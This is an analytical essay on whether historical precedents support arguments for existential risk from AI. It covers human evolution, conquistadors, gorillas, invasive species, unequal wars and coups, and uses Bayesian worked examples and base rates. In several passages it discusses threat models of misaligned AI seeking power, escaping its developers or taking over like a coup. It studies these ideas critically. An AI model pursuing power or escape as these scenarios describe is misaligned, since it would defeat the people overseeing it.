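Suppose two arguments each depend on a single premise, which has a 0.6 probability of being true. If the two premises are independent, both arguments fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one works with probability 0.84. If both arguments depend on the same premise, that probability is only 0.6. With five arguments, the figures are 0.99 and 0.6.

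Most real arguments fall somewhere in between. Suppose two arguments share a premise that has a probability of 0.8, and each also needs a premise of its own that has a probability of 0.75. Each argument still works with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The probability that at least one works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) = 0.75, and adding more arguments of this type cannot raise it above 0.8.

A shared premise does no harm if nobody doubts it. Dardashti and colleagues point out that models of black holes and of laboratory fluids always share some assumptions, such as the number of dimensions of space, but they ignore these because physicists are already confident of them. So to judge the AI analogies, we need to look for shared premises that people dispute.

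Precedents can also support different steps of one argument, and then one can't replace another. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, separates the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power from the claim that this will permanently disempower humanity. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that an AI has dangerous goals (probability 0.4) and that such an AI could defeat us (probability 0.5). The probability of catastrophe is then 0.2, and even proof that the AI could defeat us would raise it only to 0.4. So even strong evidence from the conquistadors that an AI could defeat us can't make up for weak evidence from evolution that it would have dangerous goals.

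### What each precedent needs

The table lists the main premise each precedent depends on for its relevance to AI, and what would remain of the analogy if that premise were false.

| Precedent | Premise it needs to reach AI | Theoretical argument that uses the premise | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human desires and genetic fitness | Training shapes goals much as natural selection does | Inner misalignment, which needs only a weaker version | A process can produce minds that don't pursue what it selected for |
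| The rise of human culture | AI abilities can also jump, and good behaviour won't keep up | The sharp left turn; the intelligence explosion uses only the part about speed | Progress can become much faster once knowledge accumulates |
| Humans and gorillas | Intelligence gives AI power over people, and its stable goals conflict with ours | Instrumental convergence, together with the claim that an AI seeking power would succeed | One species can control another, even without meaning to |
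| Neanderthals | AI systems and people will compete for the same resources | Instrumental convergence, because resources help with most goals | A human population can disappear without anyone planning it |
| Conquistadors | AI will have stable goals that power would serve | Instrumental convergence | A small group can end up in charge if larger groups want its help |

Instrumental convergence appears in three of the five rows. If Thorstad is right that the arguments for it fail, the gorilla and conquistador analogies can still suggest what a power-seeking AI might achieve, but they give little reason to expect one. The Neanderthal analogy is weakened slightly less, because people could lose out to AI systems that don't seek power. For instance, companies might give more and more land and electricity to data centres whose AI systems do exactly what their owners ask.

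The row on human desires is different because the precedent requires a stronger premise than the theoretical argument does. Hubinger and colleagues need only the claim that training often can't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, as in the mazes where every door is red. The precedent also requires that natural selection and AI training form goals in similar ways. If they don't, the precedent fails but the theoretical argument is unaffected. If training reliably produced the intended goals, both would fail. The precedent therefore can't support the conclusion in any case where the theoretical argument fails.

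### How much does a precedent add once we know the theory?

A precedent that can't replace a theoretical argument might still strengthen it. In the earlier numerical example, X was a general mechanism behind unintended goals, E was the gap between human desires and fitness, and H was the hypothesis that advanced AI will have dangerous unintended goals. When E had a probability of 0.9 with the mechanism and 0.6 without it, learning E raised the probability of H from 0.40 to 0.44.

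Suppose instead that someone has already read the theoretical arguments, and that these have raised their probability for X from 0.5 to 0.9. Their probability for H is now 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. If they then learn E, their probability for X becomes

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.93,

and their probability for H rises only to about 0.57. The same fact that was worth four percentage points to a newcomer is worth about one to them.

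| | Probability of H at the start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent first, then theory | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Theory first, then precedent | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The order in which someone hears the arguments doesn't change the final figure, but it affects how persuasive the precedent feels. Someone who hears about apes and condoms first may remember them as the main reason for their view, even though that view rests mostly on the theory.

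This calculation assumes that the person judged the theoretical arguments without relying on human evolution. If thinking about evolution helped convince them, their 0.9 already includes E, and they would count it twice by raising H to 0.57. If they later decided that human evolution was no guide to AI, they would have to lower X to about 0.86 and H to about 0.54.

### Could the theory depend on the precedents?

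A defender of the precedents can reply that the theoretical arguments depend on the precedents, rather than the reverse. Perhaps people have seen capable agents gain power, and so find it plausible that such agents generally do. If so, the precedents are evidence for the general premises that the theoretical arguments use.

To find out which belief supports which, we can imagine that we had never heard of the human case and ask how much reason we would still have to accept the premise. This is a better test than comparing dates. Yudkowsky was writing about the gap between human desires and fitness in 2007, twelve years before Hubinger and colleagues published their account of inner misalignment, but an idea that starts as an analogy can later gain independent support, as Schaumann's guess about meperidine did once he had tested it.

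One premise of the theoretical arguments is that AI will have stable goals. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that optimizing anything hard enough may tend to produce agents that plan towards goals. Yudkowsky's example is natural selection, which selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans. This example supports the premise only if AI training resembles natural selection in this respect, which critics of the evolutionary analogy dispute. Another reason to expect AI systems to have goals is that systems that can plan are useful, so companies have an incentive to build them. The premise would therefore still be plausible without the human example, though it would have a little less support.

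The premise that intelligence gives an agent power depends much more on the human case. Carlsmith introduces it with the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a vast open-pit mine, as signs of how much control people have over their surroundings. He then argues that human brains are far from the limit of what is possible. For example, neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can run about ten million times faster. Such comparisons show that a machine could think faster than a person, but they don't show that thinking faster would make it powerful. Most of the evidence that intelligence gives power comes from what humans have done. If human intelligence had never had much effect on the world, the theoretical case for AI risk would be much weaker.

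The defender is therefore right about this premise, and human dominance is evidence for it as well as an illustration of it. But the precedent and the theory still aren't independent lines of support, because they can fail together whichever one depends on the other. If human power turned out to come mostly from something an AI would lack, both the comparison with gorillas and the theory built on it would lose their force.

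History gives less support to the premise that AI's interests will conflict with ours. Animals and people compete because they need food and land to live. An AI needs neither, so we need a different reason to expect conflict. Carlsmith's reason is instrumental convergence, which he illustrates with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they earned rewards only for staying out of sight. They even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to get in. Carlsmith acknowledges that the environment was very simple and that nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour.

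But a wrong goal doesn't always lead to a struggle for power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. It harms the other town, but it doesn't try to acquire more computers or stop people from correcting it. He uses the theoretical arguments, not the fates of gorillas or Neanderthals, to explain why some AI systems would do those things.

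The remaining premise is that AI training resembles natural selection. Human evolution can't support this premise, so people have to compare the two processes directly.

### What if the theory supplies the link?

Sometimes the theory supplies the link between a precedent and AI. Crowther and colleagues would probably say that this begs the question, since the precedent then counts as evidence only for people who already accept the theory. Bovens and Hartmann's work suggests a less absolute answer. They consider a scientist who trusts an instrument because of a theory related to the hypothesis under test. If the theory and the hypothesis come from "the same deceitful family", a mistake in one may hide a mistake in the other. But in their model, such a connection doesn't always weaken the evidence.

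The relationship can even strengthen the evidence for a hypothesis that starts out improbable. Suppose the hypothesis that AI is dangerous has a probability of 0.2. The link, the claim that human history is a good guide to AI, has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the link is false, the human case still has a 30% chance of looking alarming. On these invented numbers, an alarming human case raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.47. If the link were equally probable overall but unrelated to the hypothesis, the probability would rise only to 0.39. The rise is larger when the two are related because the alarming case makes both more credible, and each then supports the other.

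So a sceptic can learn something from a precedent even if its link to AI comes from theory. But the benefit depends on the human case being unlikely to look alarming if it were irrelevant to AI. If the chance of it looking alarming anyway were 80% rather than 30%, the result would raise the probability of the hypothesis only to about 0.27, slightly less than with an unrelated link. The 80% figure is probably more realistic for several of the precedents, because humans would have come to dominate gorillas and use contraception whatever AI turned out to be like.

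### Are the precedents independent of one another?

Even if the precedents were independent of the theoretical arguments, they could still overlap with each other. All five involve the same species. The rise of culture, the domination of other animals and the disappearance of the Neanderthals may also be parts of a single event, the spread of modern humans across the world. If people gained power over gorillas by accumulating knowledge, then the precedent about gorillas describes an effect of the rise of culture.

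Counting one event as three precedents can make a large difference. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that more capable groups generally gain control over less capable ones, and each precedent has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for that claim. Three independent precedents would raise the probability to 0.77. If the three were really one piece of evidence, the probability should rise only to 0.60.

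The conquests add more variety. They happened within recorded history, between groups of people with similar brains, so we can learn things from them about alliances and organization that we can't learn from gorillas. But if human desires explain why people so often seek power, the conquests and the domination of other animals are both poor guides to how an AI without those desires would behave.

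Whether the precedents are independent also depends on which part of each one we doubt. Their historical facts are largely separate. If historians showed that smallpox alone defeated the Aztecs, that wouldn't change what we know about Neanderthals or about women's use of contraception. But the precedents' links to AI are much less separate. If researchers found that advanced AI systems don't hold on to goals of their own, the gorilla and conquistador analogies would both lose most of their relevance. Better historical research can therefore make individual precedents more accurate without making them much more independent as evidence about AI.

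Examples from other species would add variety, since a peculiarity of humans could not explain them. Critics of the analogies supplied most of the ones in the debate, including elephants, which live without clear hierarchies, and chimpanzees, which never controlled the fate of mice.

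## Were the analogies chosen because they fit the conclusion?

People who cite precedents for AI risk seldom mention elephants or mice, which raises the question of how they chose the examples they do mention. In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accused people who warn about AI of often picking an analogy for the image it evokes, when other comparisons would be just as natural.

Barnett gives the example of a podcast interview in which Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when it is small, but however well you treat it, it could tear off your face when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, and suspects that a friendly dog would have undermined her point. He also asks why people who want to know what goals an AI is likely to acquire compare its training to natural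 selection and not to the learning that happens within one person's life, which Pope considers a closer match.

Barnett accepts that comparisons to chimpanzees and evolution can show that misalignment is possible. He objects when people use them to describe what AI will probably be like. He also thinks these people apply a double standard, because they quickly find the flaws in comparing AI to a toaster but don't examine their own comparisons as strictly. He remembers getting much more criticism on AI risk forums for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he would expect for comparing it to aliens, which nobody has ever met. He admits that his memory may be unreliable.

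### What Barnett's readers replied

One reader asked whether anyone had ever embraced all analogies. Everyone uses the ones they find relevant and criticizes the rest, so rejecting a comparison between AI and toasters is not suspicious in itself. But someone may find a comparison with chimpanzees relevant because they already expect AI to be dangerous, so choosing analogies by relevance doesn't rule out choosing them to fit the conclusion.

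Another reader argued that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and each one took a long time. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, which resembles dog breeding, whereas hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees for tameness. The reader's point would matter most if people found AI systems already formed, as they find wild animals. Since developers shape the systems they release, Barnett has the better argument, although the reader is right that domestication was slow and remains incomplete.

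A third reader defended the interview, arguing that the host had also raised the idea of AI as a tool, like Google Maps, and that considering several pictures of AI guards against bias. Barnett replied that most intelligent optimists in 2024 didn't think AI was like Google Maps. The choice of analogies can still be biased if the one chosen for the other side is weak.

Some readers tried to explain the double standard. One wrote that people have limited time, so they mostly criticize bad arguments for conclusions they think are false. The same reader added that wrongly trusting AI could kill us all, which is worse than losing some of its benefits by wrongly fearing it. That difference is a good reason to take alarming possibilities seriously, but it doesn't make them more probable.

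The best reply was that we should judge the point someone is making rather than the thing they compare AI to. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody complains that the two are very different. One AI researcher said he rarely uses an analogy without explaining the mechanism it shares with the technical subject. Stating the shared mechanism can make the selection fair, because other people can check it and apply it to examples the speaker left out.

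Cotra's reason for rejecting the Google Maps analogy doesn't assume that AI is dangerous. Programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code that does it, but nobody produces modern AI systems that way. The same reason rules out toasters. However, it doesn't favour the chimpanzee over the golden retriever, because nobody wrote code for the dog's behaviour either.

### Does it matter whether a theory was made to fit?

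Philosophers have a related debate about scientific theories. Dellsén explains the usual terms in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. A hypothesis accommodates data if it was designed to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A theory can therefore predict a fact that everyone already knew. Astronomers had long known about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, but many people say that Einstein predicted it, because he apparently didn't use it to construct general relativity.

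In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus imagine three scientists. The first makes a prediction and then confirms it by experiment. The second collects evidence and changes her theory to fit. The third does the same as the second but announces her result as a prediction. Predictivists think the first scientist has the best support for her theory, so in their view the third is lying about something that bears on whether her theory is true. Their opponents think all three theories have equal support.

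Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is in itself better than accommodation. Many philosophers find this mysterious, because a theory's origin does not seem to affect whether it is true. Weak predictivism is the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes the theory more credible.

The philosopher Peter Lipton thinks successful prediction is a sign that nobody has fudged the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example of fudging from the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. When chemists found that some things gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the evidence but clashed with what people knew about matter. Scientists don't always notice when they are fudging, so an outsider has reason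 to be wary of a theory that someone adjusted to fit the evidence.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer aiming at the truth. If a theory fits evidence that the theorist didn't use, that suggests her aim is good. If she designed the theory to fit, we learn no more about her aim than we would about that of an archer who paints the target around her arrow. White considers this a strong form of predictivism, because even well-informed scientists can't be sure how reliable their methods are.

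The opposing view is that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. Syrjänen (2022) defends a version of this view in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*. On this view, whether Einstein knew that gravity bends light when he developed general relativity is an accident of history, and it would be odd to trust the theory less if he had known. John Maynard Keynes argued that predictivism appears true only because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and that reason provides the extra support.

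A hypothesis designed to fit the data can also have excellent support. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average exam score from a list of every student's score. The calculated average has to fit the list, but a false average would not.

Mayo still objects to searching through data for something that fits. One study compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to be correlated by chance, so reporting only those would mislead people.

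Barnett's charge is like Mayo's objection, and taking the logical view doesn't answer it, because someone who thinks only logic matters must still consider all the evidence. That includes how many cases the advocate looked at and what happened in the ones they left out.

### Choosing three cases out of twenty

An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose someone could compare advanced AI to 20 past cases. Each case has a 0.6 chance of fitting the argument for AI risk if such cases have a general tendency to end badly, and a 0.3 chance if they don't. The cases are otherwise independent.

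If someone draws three cases blindly and all three fit, the likelihood ratio is

0.6³ / 0.3³ = 0.216 / 0.027 = 8.

A person who thought the tendency was as likely as not should now give it a probability of 0.89.

Now suppose an advocate looks through all 20 cases and presents three that fit. This requires only that at least three of them do. Without the tendency, the probability of this is

1 − 0.7²⁰ − (20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹) − (190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸) = 0.965.

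If the tendency exists, the probability that the audience hears these three stories is almost exactly 1, and it is nearly as high if the tendency doesn't exist. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.04, so hearing the stories raises the probability of the tendency from 0.50 to 0.51.

The table shows how the value of three fitting cases depends on how many the advocate could choose from.

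| Cases to choose from | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the tendency, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 0.51 |

Presenting more cases strengthens the evidence a little. If the advocate picks five fitting cases out of 20, the likelihood ratio is 1.3, compared with 32 if five cases drawn blindly all fit. If the advocate presented three fitting cases and we then discovered that none of the other 17 fitted, the evidence would count against the tendency by about 1,700 to 1.

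Even an honest advocate can end up with a selection of analogies that favors the conclusion, because alarming stories are easier to remember and people repeat the ones they have heard. Together, a community can search through hundreds of cases even if each member has considered only a few. The pool of comparisons is large. Barnett lists ten that people have used in discussing AI risk, including octopuses, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus, corporations and the sorcerer's apprentice.

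A stated causal reason for using an analogy helps because it leaves fewer cases to choose from. Soares says there is only "one real example of intelligence being developed". If he is right, he had no other cases to choose from, and on the same invented numbers the human case would have a likelihood ratio of 2. If he could also have chosen learning within a lifetime, and would have presented whichever case fitted, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. So Barnett's charge only modestly weakens the evolutionary precedent, and the objection that a genome could not have specified the goal is more serious.

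This objection is stronger against the conquest analogies. Kokotajlo chose three successful expeditions from the many in history. Only a systematic sample could show how common such takeovers are.

The reason for choosing the cases must also not depend on how they turned out. If someone considers only encounters in which a more capable group destroyed a less capable one, every case will fit the conclusion.

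### When did evolution enter the argument?

If people chose the evolutionary precedent to fit a conclusion they already held, the conclusion should appear in their writing before the precedent does. Yudkowsky wrote much of the early literature on AI risk, so his work is the natural place to check.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, already wrote that "the future of humanity" was at stake. He imagined a sceptic describing a scenario in which an AI, asked to solve a famous mathematical problem, turns the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity along the way. But he thought such scenarios mostly came from imagining AI as too human.

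He used evolution there for almost the opposite purpose from the one it serves today. He attributed stories about wars between humans and AIs to evolved human instincts. One of his headings is "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", and in another he calls a human-style political rebellion by AIs an "absurdity". Pinker, Zador and LeCun later used similar reasoning to argue that people should worry less about AI.

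In *What is Friendly AI?*, written around the same time, Yudkowsky argued that complicated human drives would not appear in a computer program on their own, any more than pepperoni pizzas would start growing on palm trees. He called reasoning by analogy with humans "exactly the wrong way to think about Friendly AI".

This is consistent with his later use of the precedent. In 2001 he warned against assuming that an AI would have human traits, whereas his later argument is about unintended goals of any kind.

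By 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky was already warning in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This example of training producing the wrong goal doesn't depend on human evolution.

His post *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* followed in November 2007. It describes, as Soares later did, how the taste for sugar and fat outlived its usefulness, but it discusses only biology, not AI. A reader asked in the comments whether the same idea explained the popularity of birth control. Writers on AI alignment later used the post and were still linking to it in December 2025.

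So Yudkowsky was writing about the danger at least six years before he published this post, and about training that produces the wrong goal at least three years before it. But publication dates are only a rough guide to what influenced him. The post's title comes from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whose work dates from 1992, so he could have had the human case in mind much earlier.

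A critic can object whether his conclusion or the precedent came first. If he reached his conclusion first, he may have looked for a precedent to fit it. But then he didn't use the precedent to construct his theory, so in Dellsén's sense the theory predicted the gap between human desires and fitness, as general relativity predicted the shift in Mercury's orbit. If the precedent came first, he can't have picked it to support an existing theory, but he may have designed the theory to fit it. To tell whether he chose the analogy because it fit his conclusion, we would need to know whether he would have told readers about human evolution if people had turned out to care only about fitness, and the order of events can't show this.

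Old facts do have one advantage. Dellsén points out that when someone designs a hypothesis to fit existing data, we have less reason to suspect that anyone faked the data to support it. The Swedish officials who recorded births and deaths in the twentieth century, for instance, can't have been trying to support a theory about AI.

### Did anyone make a prediction they could check?

If someone had used human evolution to make a dated prediction of a surprising result in AI, and had stated in advance what would count as failure, it would matter much less how they had found the analogy.

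For example, someone could have written in 2007 that by 2020, most systems trained by reward in one kind of maze would pursue the wrong object when researchers changed the maze. The 2007 post contains no such prediction. Soares predicts only that the sharp left turn will happen "at some point", when an AI becomes general enough. If an AI became more capable and still behaved well, he could say it was not yet general enough. Kokotajlo did write down predictions before reading more about the conquistadors, but they were about the history of Mexico and Peru.

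Even a successful prediction might not have supported the evolutionary precedent much, because Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning about proxies, which doesn't depend on human evolution, would have led to a similar prediction. To support the precedent itself, the prediction would have to concern something that evolution suggests and their reasoning doesn't, such as how often unintended goals appear or how long they last.

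### Do optimists select their analogies too?

Barnett ended his criticism by describing the future he expects, in which AIs will be "born directly into our society", share our concepts, work alongside us and befriend hundreds of millions of people. One reader pointed out that this makes AIs sound like children, who rarely grow up wanting to kill everyone. If the passage had begun by describing incomprehensible alien minds, it would be frightening to read that they would be numerous and everywhere. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage as a description, not an argument, and added a paragraph to make this clearer.

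Other optimists compare AI training more directly to raising children. A reader complained that Pope and Nora Belrose, another critic of the case for AI risk, treat aligning an AI as similar to aligning a person, except that developers can also see and change everything inside the AI. The reader doubted that an AI would absorb human concepts as easily as a child does. Children inherit brains much like their parents', so the fact that upbringing usually works for them may be weak evidence about machines.

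The analogies to domestication and tools were selective too. Boudry and Friederich chose obedient dogs, although they acknowledged that breeders have also produced vicious ones. Pinker chose jet planes, which don't carry off cattle because they have no goals of their own.

The earlier calculation applies equally to optimists. Suppose every case that doesn't fit the argument for AI risk is reassuring. Even if the dangerous tendency exists, each case then has a 0.4 chance of being reassuring, and an optimist with 20 to choose from has a 99.6% chance of finding at least three. Three reassuring cases selected this way are almost worthless as evidence that AI is safe.

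Hearing from both sides doesn't solve the problem. If a pessimist presents three alarming cases and an optimist presents three reassuring ones, the audience learns only that at least three of each exist, which was very likely from the start.

One of Barnett's readers suggested that anyone who uses an analogy should also describe a plausible alternative and explain which one AI resembles more. Under that rule, Cotra would have had to say why she expected an AI to turn out more like the chimpanzee than the golden retriever. Her answer would have needed to cover how developers train AI systems and what they select for, and other people could have checked it.

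## What do the base rates look like when cases are not hand-picked?

Barnett accepts that past cases can be evidence if someone uses them to establish a base rate, or how often an outcome happens in cases of a given kind. He asks anyone who does this to search deliberately for every relevant case, including those that evoke the wrong image.

Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) describes what can happen without such a search. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, officials judged Milford Haven in Wales the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

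Although there are no past cases of superhuman AI to count, ecologists and political scientists have counted what happens when new species arrive in an area, when unequal sides fight, and when armed forces could overthrow a government.

### Newcomers in nature

Ecologists' "tens rule" holds that about 10% of species introduced to a new region establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive, so about 1 introduced species in 100 becomes invasive. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, note that the original analysis covered only small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia.

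Other samples give very different rates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of the vertebrates people had moved between the two continents established themselves, and about half of those spread, so about 1 in 4 became invasive rather than 1 in 100. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012), in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, examined 206 successful and 165 failed introductions of amphibians worldwide, a 56% success rate for establishment alone. The Ecological Society of America reports that the share of established plants that became invasive ranged from 7.2% to 33.8% in Pfadenhauer and Bradley's data.

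Jeschke and Strayer also tested the idea that Eurasian species are exceptionally good invaders. Europe had sent a larger proportion of its species across the Atlantic than North America had, but species moving in either direction were about equally likely to succeed. Someone who counted only the successful invaders could mistake more attempts for greater ability. The same mistake is possible with European conquerors, who also made many attempts.

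Becoming invasive is much less serious than wiping out another species. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, alien species are a listed cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. To estimate the danger from a newcomer, however, we need the share of alien species that contribute to extinctions, not the share of extinctions that involve alien species. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, counts more than 37,000 established alien species, or roughly 120 for each of these recorded extinctions. This ratio is only a rough guide, because some newcomers have helped cause several extinctions and many extinctions go unrecorded.

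Predators, rather than competitors, caused most of the animal extinctions. *Biotic Globalization* (2003) concludes that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction. Some ecologists think this is too reassuring. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* argues that plants die out slowly and can survive as dormant seeds, so low extinction rates so far may be misleading. A mathematical model in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* suggests that competition can eliminate similar native species from an area after a long, gradual decline.

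If AI systems took over land and energy that people need, they would be competitors, and this record suggests that extinction would be rare or slow. If they attacked people, they would be more like predators. We can't tell from the ecological data which to expect.

### Wars between unequal sides

Kokotajlo's three conquests were all victories for the side with fewer people. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft uses a sample of 200 wars between 1800 and 2003. He measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He includes a war only if the stronger side still had at least five times the power of the weaker one.

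The stronger side won 71.5% of these wars, but its success rate fell steadily:

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The table leaves out the two most recent wars, in Afghanistan and Iraq. The overall figure is 71.5% only if both count as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban returned to power in 2021, so a historian compiling the list today might count Afghanistan differently.

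Arreguin-Toft argues that the interaction between the two sides' strategies matters more than their relative power at the start. Other explanations for the trend are that modern weapons spread to weaker countries, that nationalism made people more willing to resist foreign rule, and that democracies fight such wars less effectively than dictatorships. We need to know which is right before applying the figures to AI. A public that tires of a war can make a democracy withdraw, but an AI acting on its own would have no voters. If a weaker side can choose a strategy that cancels out its opponent's strength, however, people might be able to use one against an AI.

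It is also unclear whether an AI would count as the stronger or the weaker side. The dataset does not count technology towards power, so Cortés without his allies would be the weaker side, and so would an AI that had just escaped from its developers. An AI that already controlled large armies would be the stronger side. Weaker sides won 28.5% of the time, but most of those wins were not takeovers. A weaker side can win by making the stronger one give up, as North Vietnam did with the United States.

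The dataset also includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so it omits societies that surrendered without much fighting and unequal neighbours that stayed at peace.

### Societies that Europeans did not conquer

A fair test of the conquest analogy would include every society that met better-armed Europeans. There seems to be no standard list of these encounters, but several ended differently from those in Mexico and Peru. Japan expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and Europeans never colonized it. Siam, now Thailand, also kept its independence. The Mapuche held most of their land in southern Chile against the Spanish empire for more than two centuries and lost it to the Chilean state in the late nineteenth century. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697, more than 170 years after the Aztec capital.

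Anyone compiling the full list would have to choose a date at which to judge the outcomes. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, came under Italian occupation in 1936 and regained its independence in 1941, so it could count as a success or a failure. They would also have to choose whether to count societies or people. Europeans conquered many small societies in the Americas, so counting societies would make conquest look normal. But in 1700 most of the world's people lived in Asia under rulers whom Europeans had not conquered, so counting people would make it look unusual.

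A society that can hold out for two centuries has time to copy its opponent's weapons and learn its methods. People might have much less time against AI systems that can improve quickly, although we can't use the history of conquest to estimate how much.

### Armed forces that could seize power

In most countries, the armed forces could overpower the civilians who give them orders. This resembles one common fear about AI, that a servant becomes stronger than its master. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts by soldiers or other insiders between 1950 and 2010. About half of them (227) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days.

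That figure covers only people who tried, and people who could have taken power by force usually did not try. The world had very roughly 140 independent countries on average over those 61 years, or about 8,500 years of government in total. On this estimate, there was one coup attempt for about every 19 years of government and one successful coup for about every 38.

Optimists can take this as evidence that power alone does not make a servant rebel. Pessimists can reply that soldiers have families among the civilians they would be overthrowing, share most of their values, and often refuse to fire on them. An AI might lack all of these restraints. Even a low annual risk adds up over time. If the chance of a successful coup were 1 in 38 every year, a country would have about a 74% chance of at least one in 50 years. Real countries differ greatly, and some have never had a coup, but anyone using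 this class to forecast AI takeover would have to specify the number of years the forecast covers.

### Which class does AI belong to?

Smokers, marathon runners and 60-year-olds have different death rates, and one person can belong to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases from which we take a base rate, and one event can belong to many.

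The table shows how much the choice could matter for AI.

| What we count | Rate | When AI would belong in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded extinctions for each established alien species | about 1 in 120 | It spreads widely but is seldom a direct threat to people |
| Successful coups in each year of government | about 1 in 38 | It could take power but usually doesn't try |
| Vertebrates that became invasive after people moved them across the Atlantic | about 1 in 4 | It spreads on its own once people release it |
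| Unequal wars won by the weaker side | 28.5% | It fights people with few resources |
| Coup attempts that succeeded | about 50% | It works inside human institutions and tries to take over |
| Unequal wars won by the stronger side | 71.5% | It already has far greater forces than people do |

Averaging the rates wouldn't solve the problem. The average of the six is about 30%, but it would fall if we added another class in which disasters are rare, and such a class is easy to find. The rates also measure different outcomes, and rabbits spreading across a continent is not comparable to taking over a government.

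The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works for an insurer, who can look up death rates for smokers aged 60. The narrowest class for superhuman AI has no members yet, and each time we widen it, we have to judge which differences we can ignore.

Choosing a base rate requires a theory of what matters. The two rates for coups come from the same 227 events, but one is nearly 19 times the other. Someone who believes that instrumental convergence would lead a capable AI to seek power will use the rate among attempts. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that the arguments for this fail has no reason to leave out the years without a coup attempt. So even with a complete dataset, which removes the bias from hand-picking cases, the choice of rate still depends on the theoretical arguments.

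In these datasets, newcomers and weaker sides win often enough that we can't dismiss the possibility, and superior power doesn't guarantee victory. These results don't give a probability of human extinction, which no historical dataset could include because nobody would have been left to record it.

### Reference class tennis

Debates about base rates often turn into what people in the AI risk debate call "reference class tennis". One person says AI is like a new species, another replies that it is like any other new technology, and they keep trading comparisons without settling anything.

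In a response to Barnett, Kokotajlo suggested that anyone may offer an analogy, but that it should count as weak evidence, which a reference class or a detailed model can override. He considers it fair to answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, as long as both people soon move on to discussing how each one resembles AI and how it differs. He also thinks that reference classes and analogies differ only in degree. A set of cases is a better reference class the harder it is to counter with a rival set, so people who keep trading rival sets are really using analogies.

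Green and Armstrong repeat an anecdote that shows what a good reference class looks like. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team designing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected the work to take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar teams. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Nobody on the team had reason to object that other curriculum projects were the wrong comparison.

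By Kokotajlo's test, every row in the table above is an analogy when applied to AI. The test is useful, but it measures agreement, and people can agree on a bad comparison, as the officials who compared Eastport with Milford Haven apparently did.

One of Barnett's readers questioned whether the alternatives to analogy are any better. Barnett describes his own hopeful picture of AI as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but the reader objected that he gave no explicit model and that deciding what counts as straightforward is also an informal judgement. The reader argued that an analogy at least lets other people see the argument. This is a fair criticism of Barnett's picture, though people can check a forecast from a trend as new data arrive.

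### Does a structured search improve forecasts?

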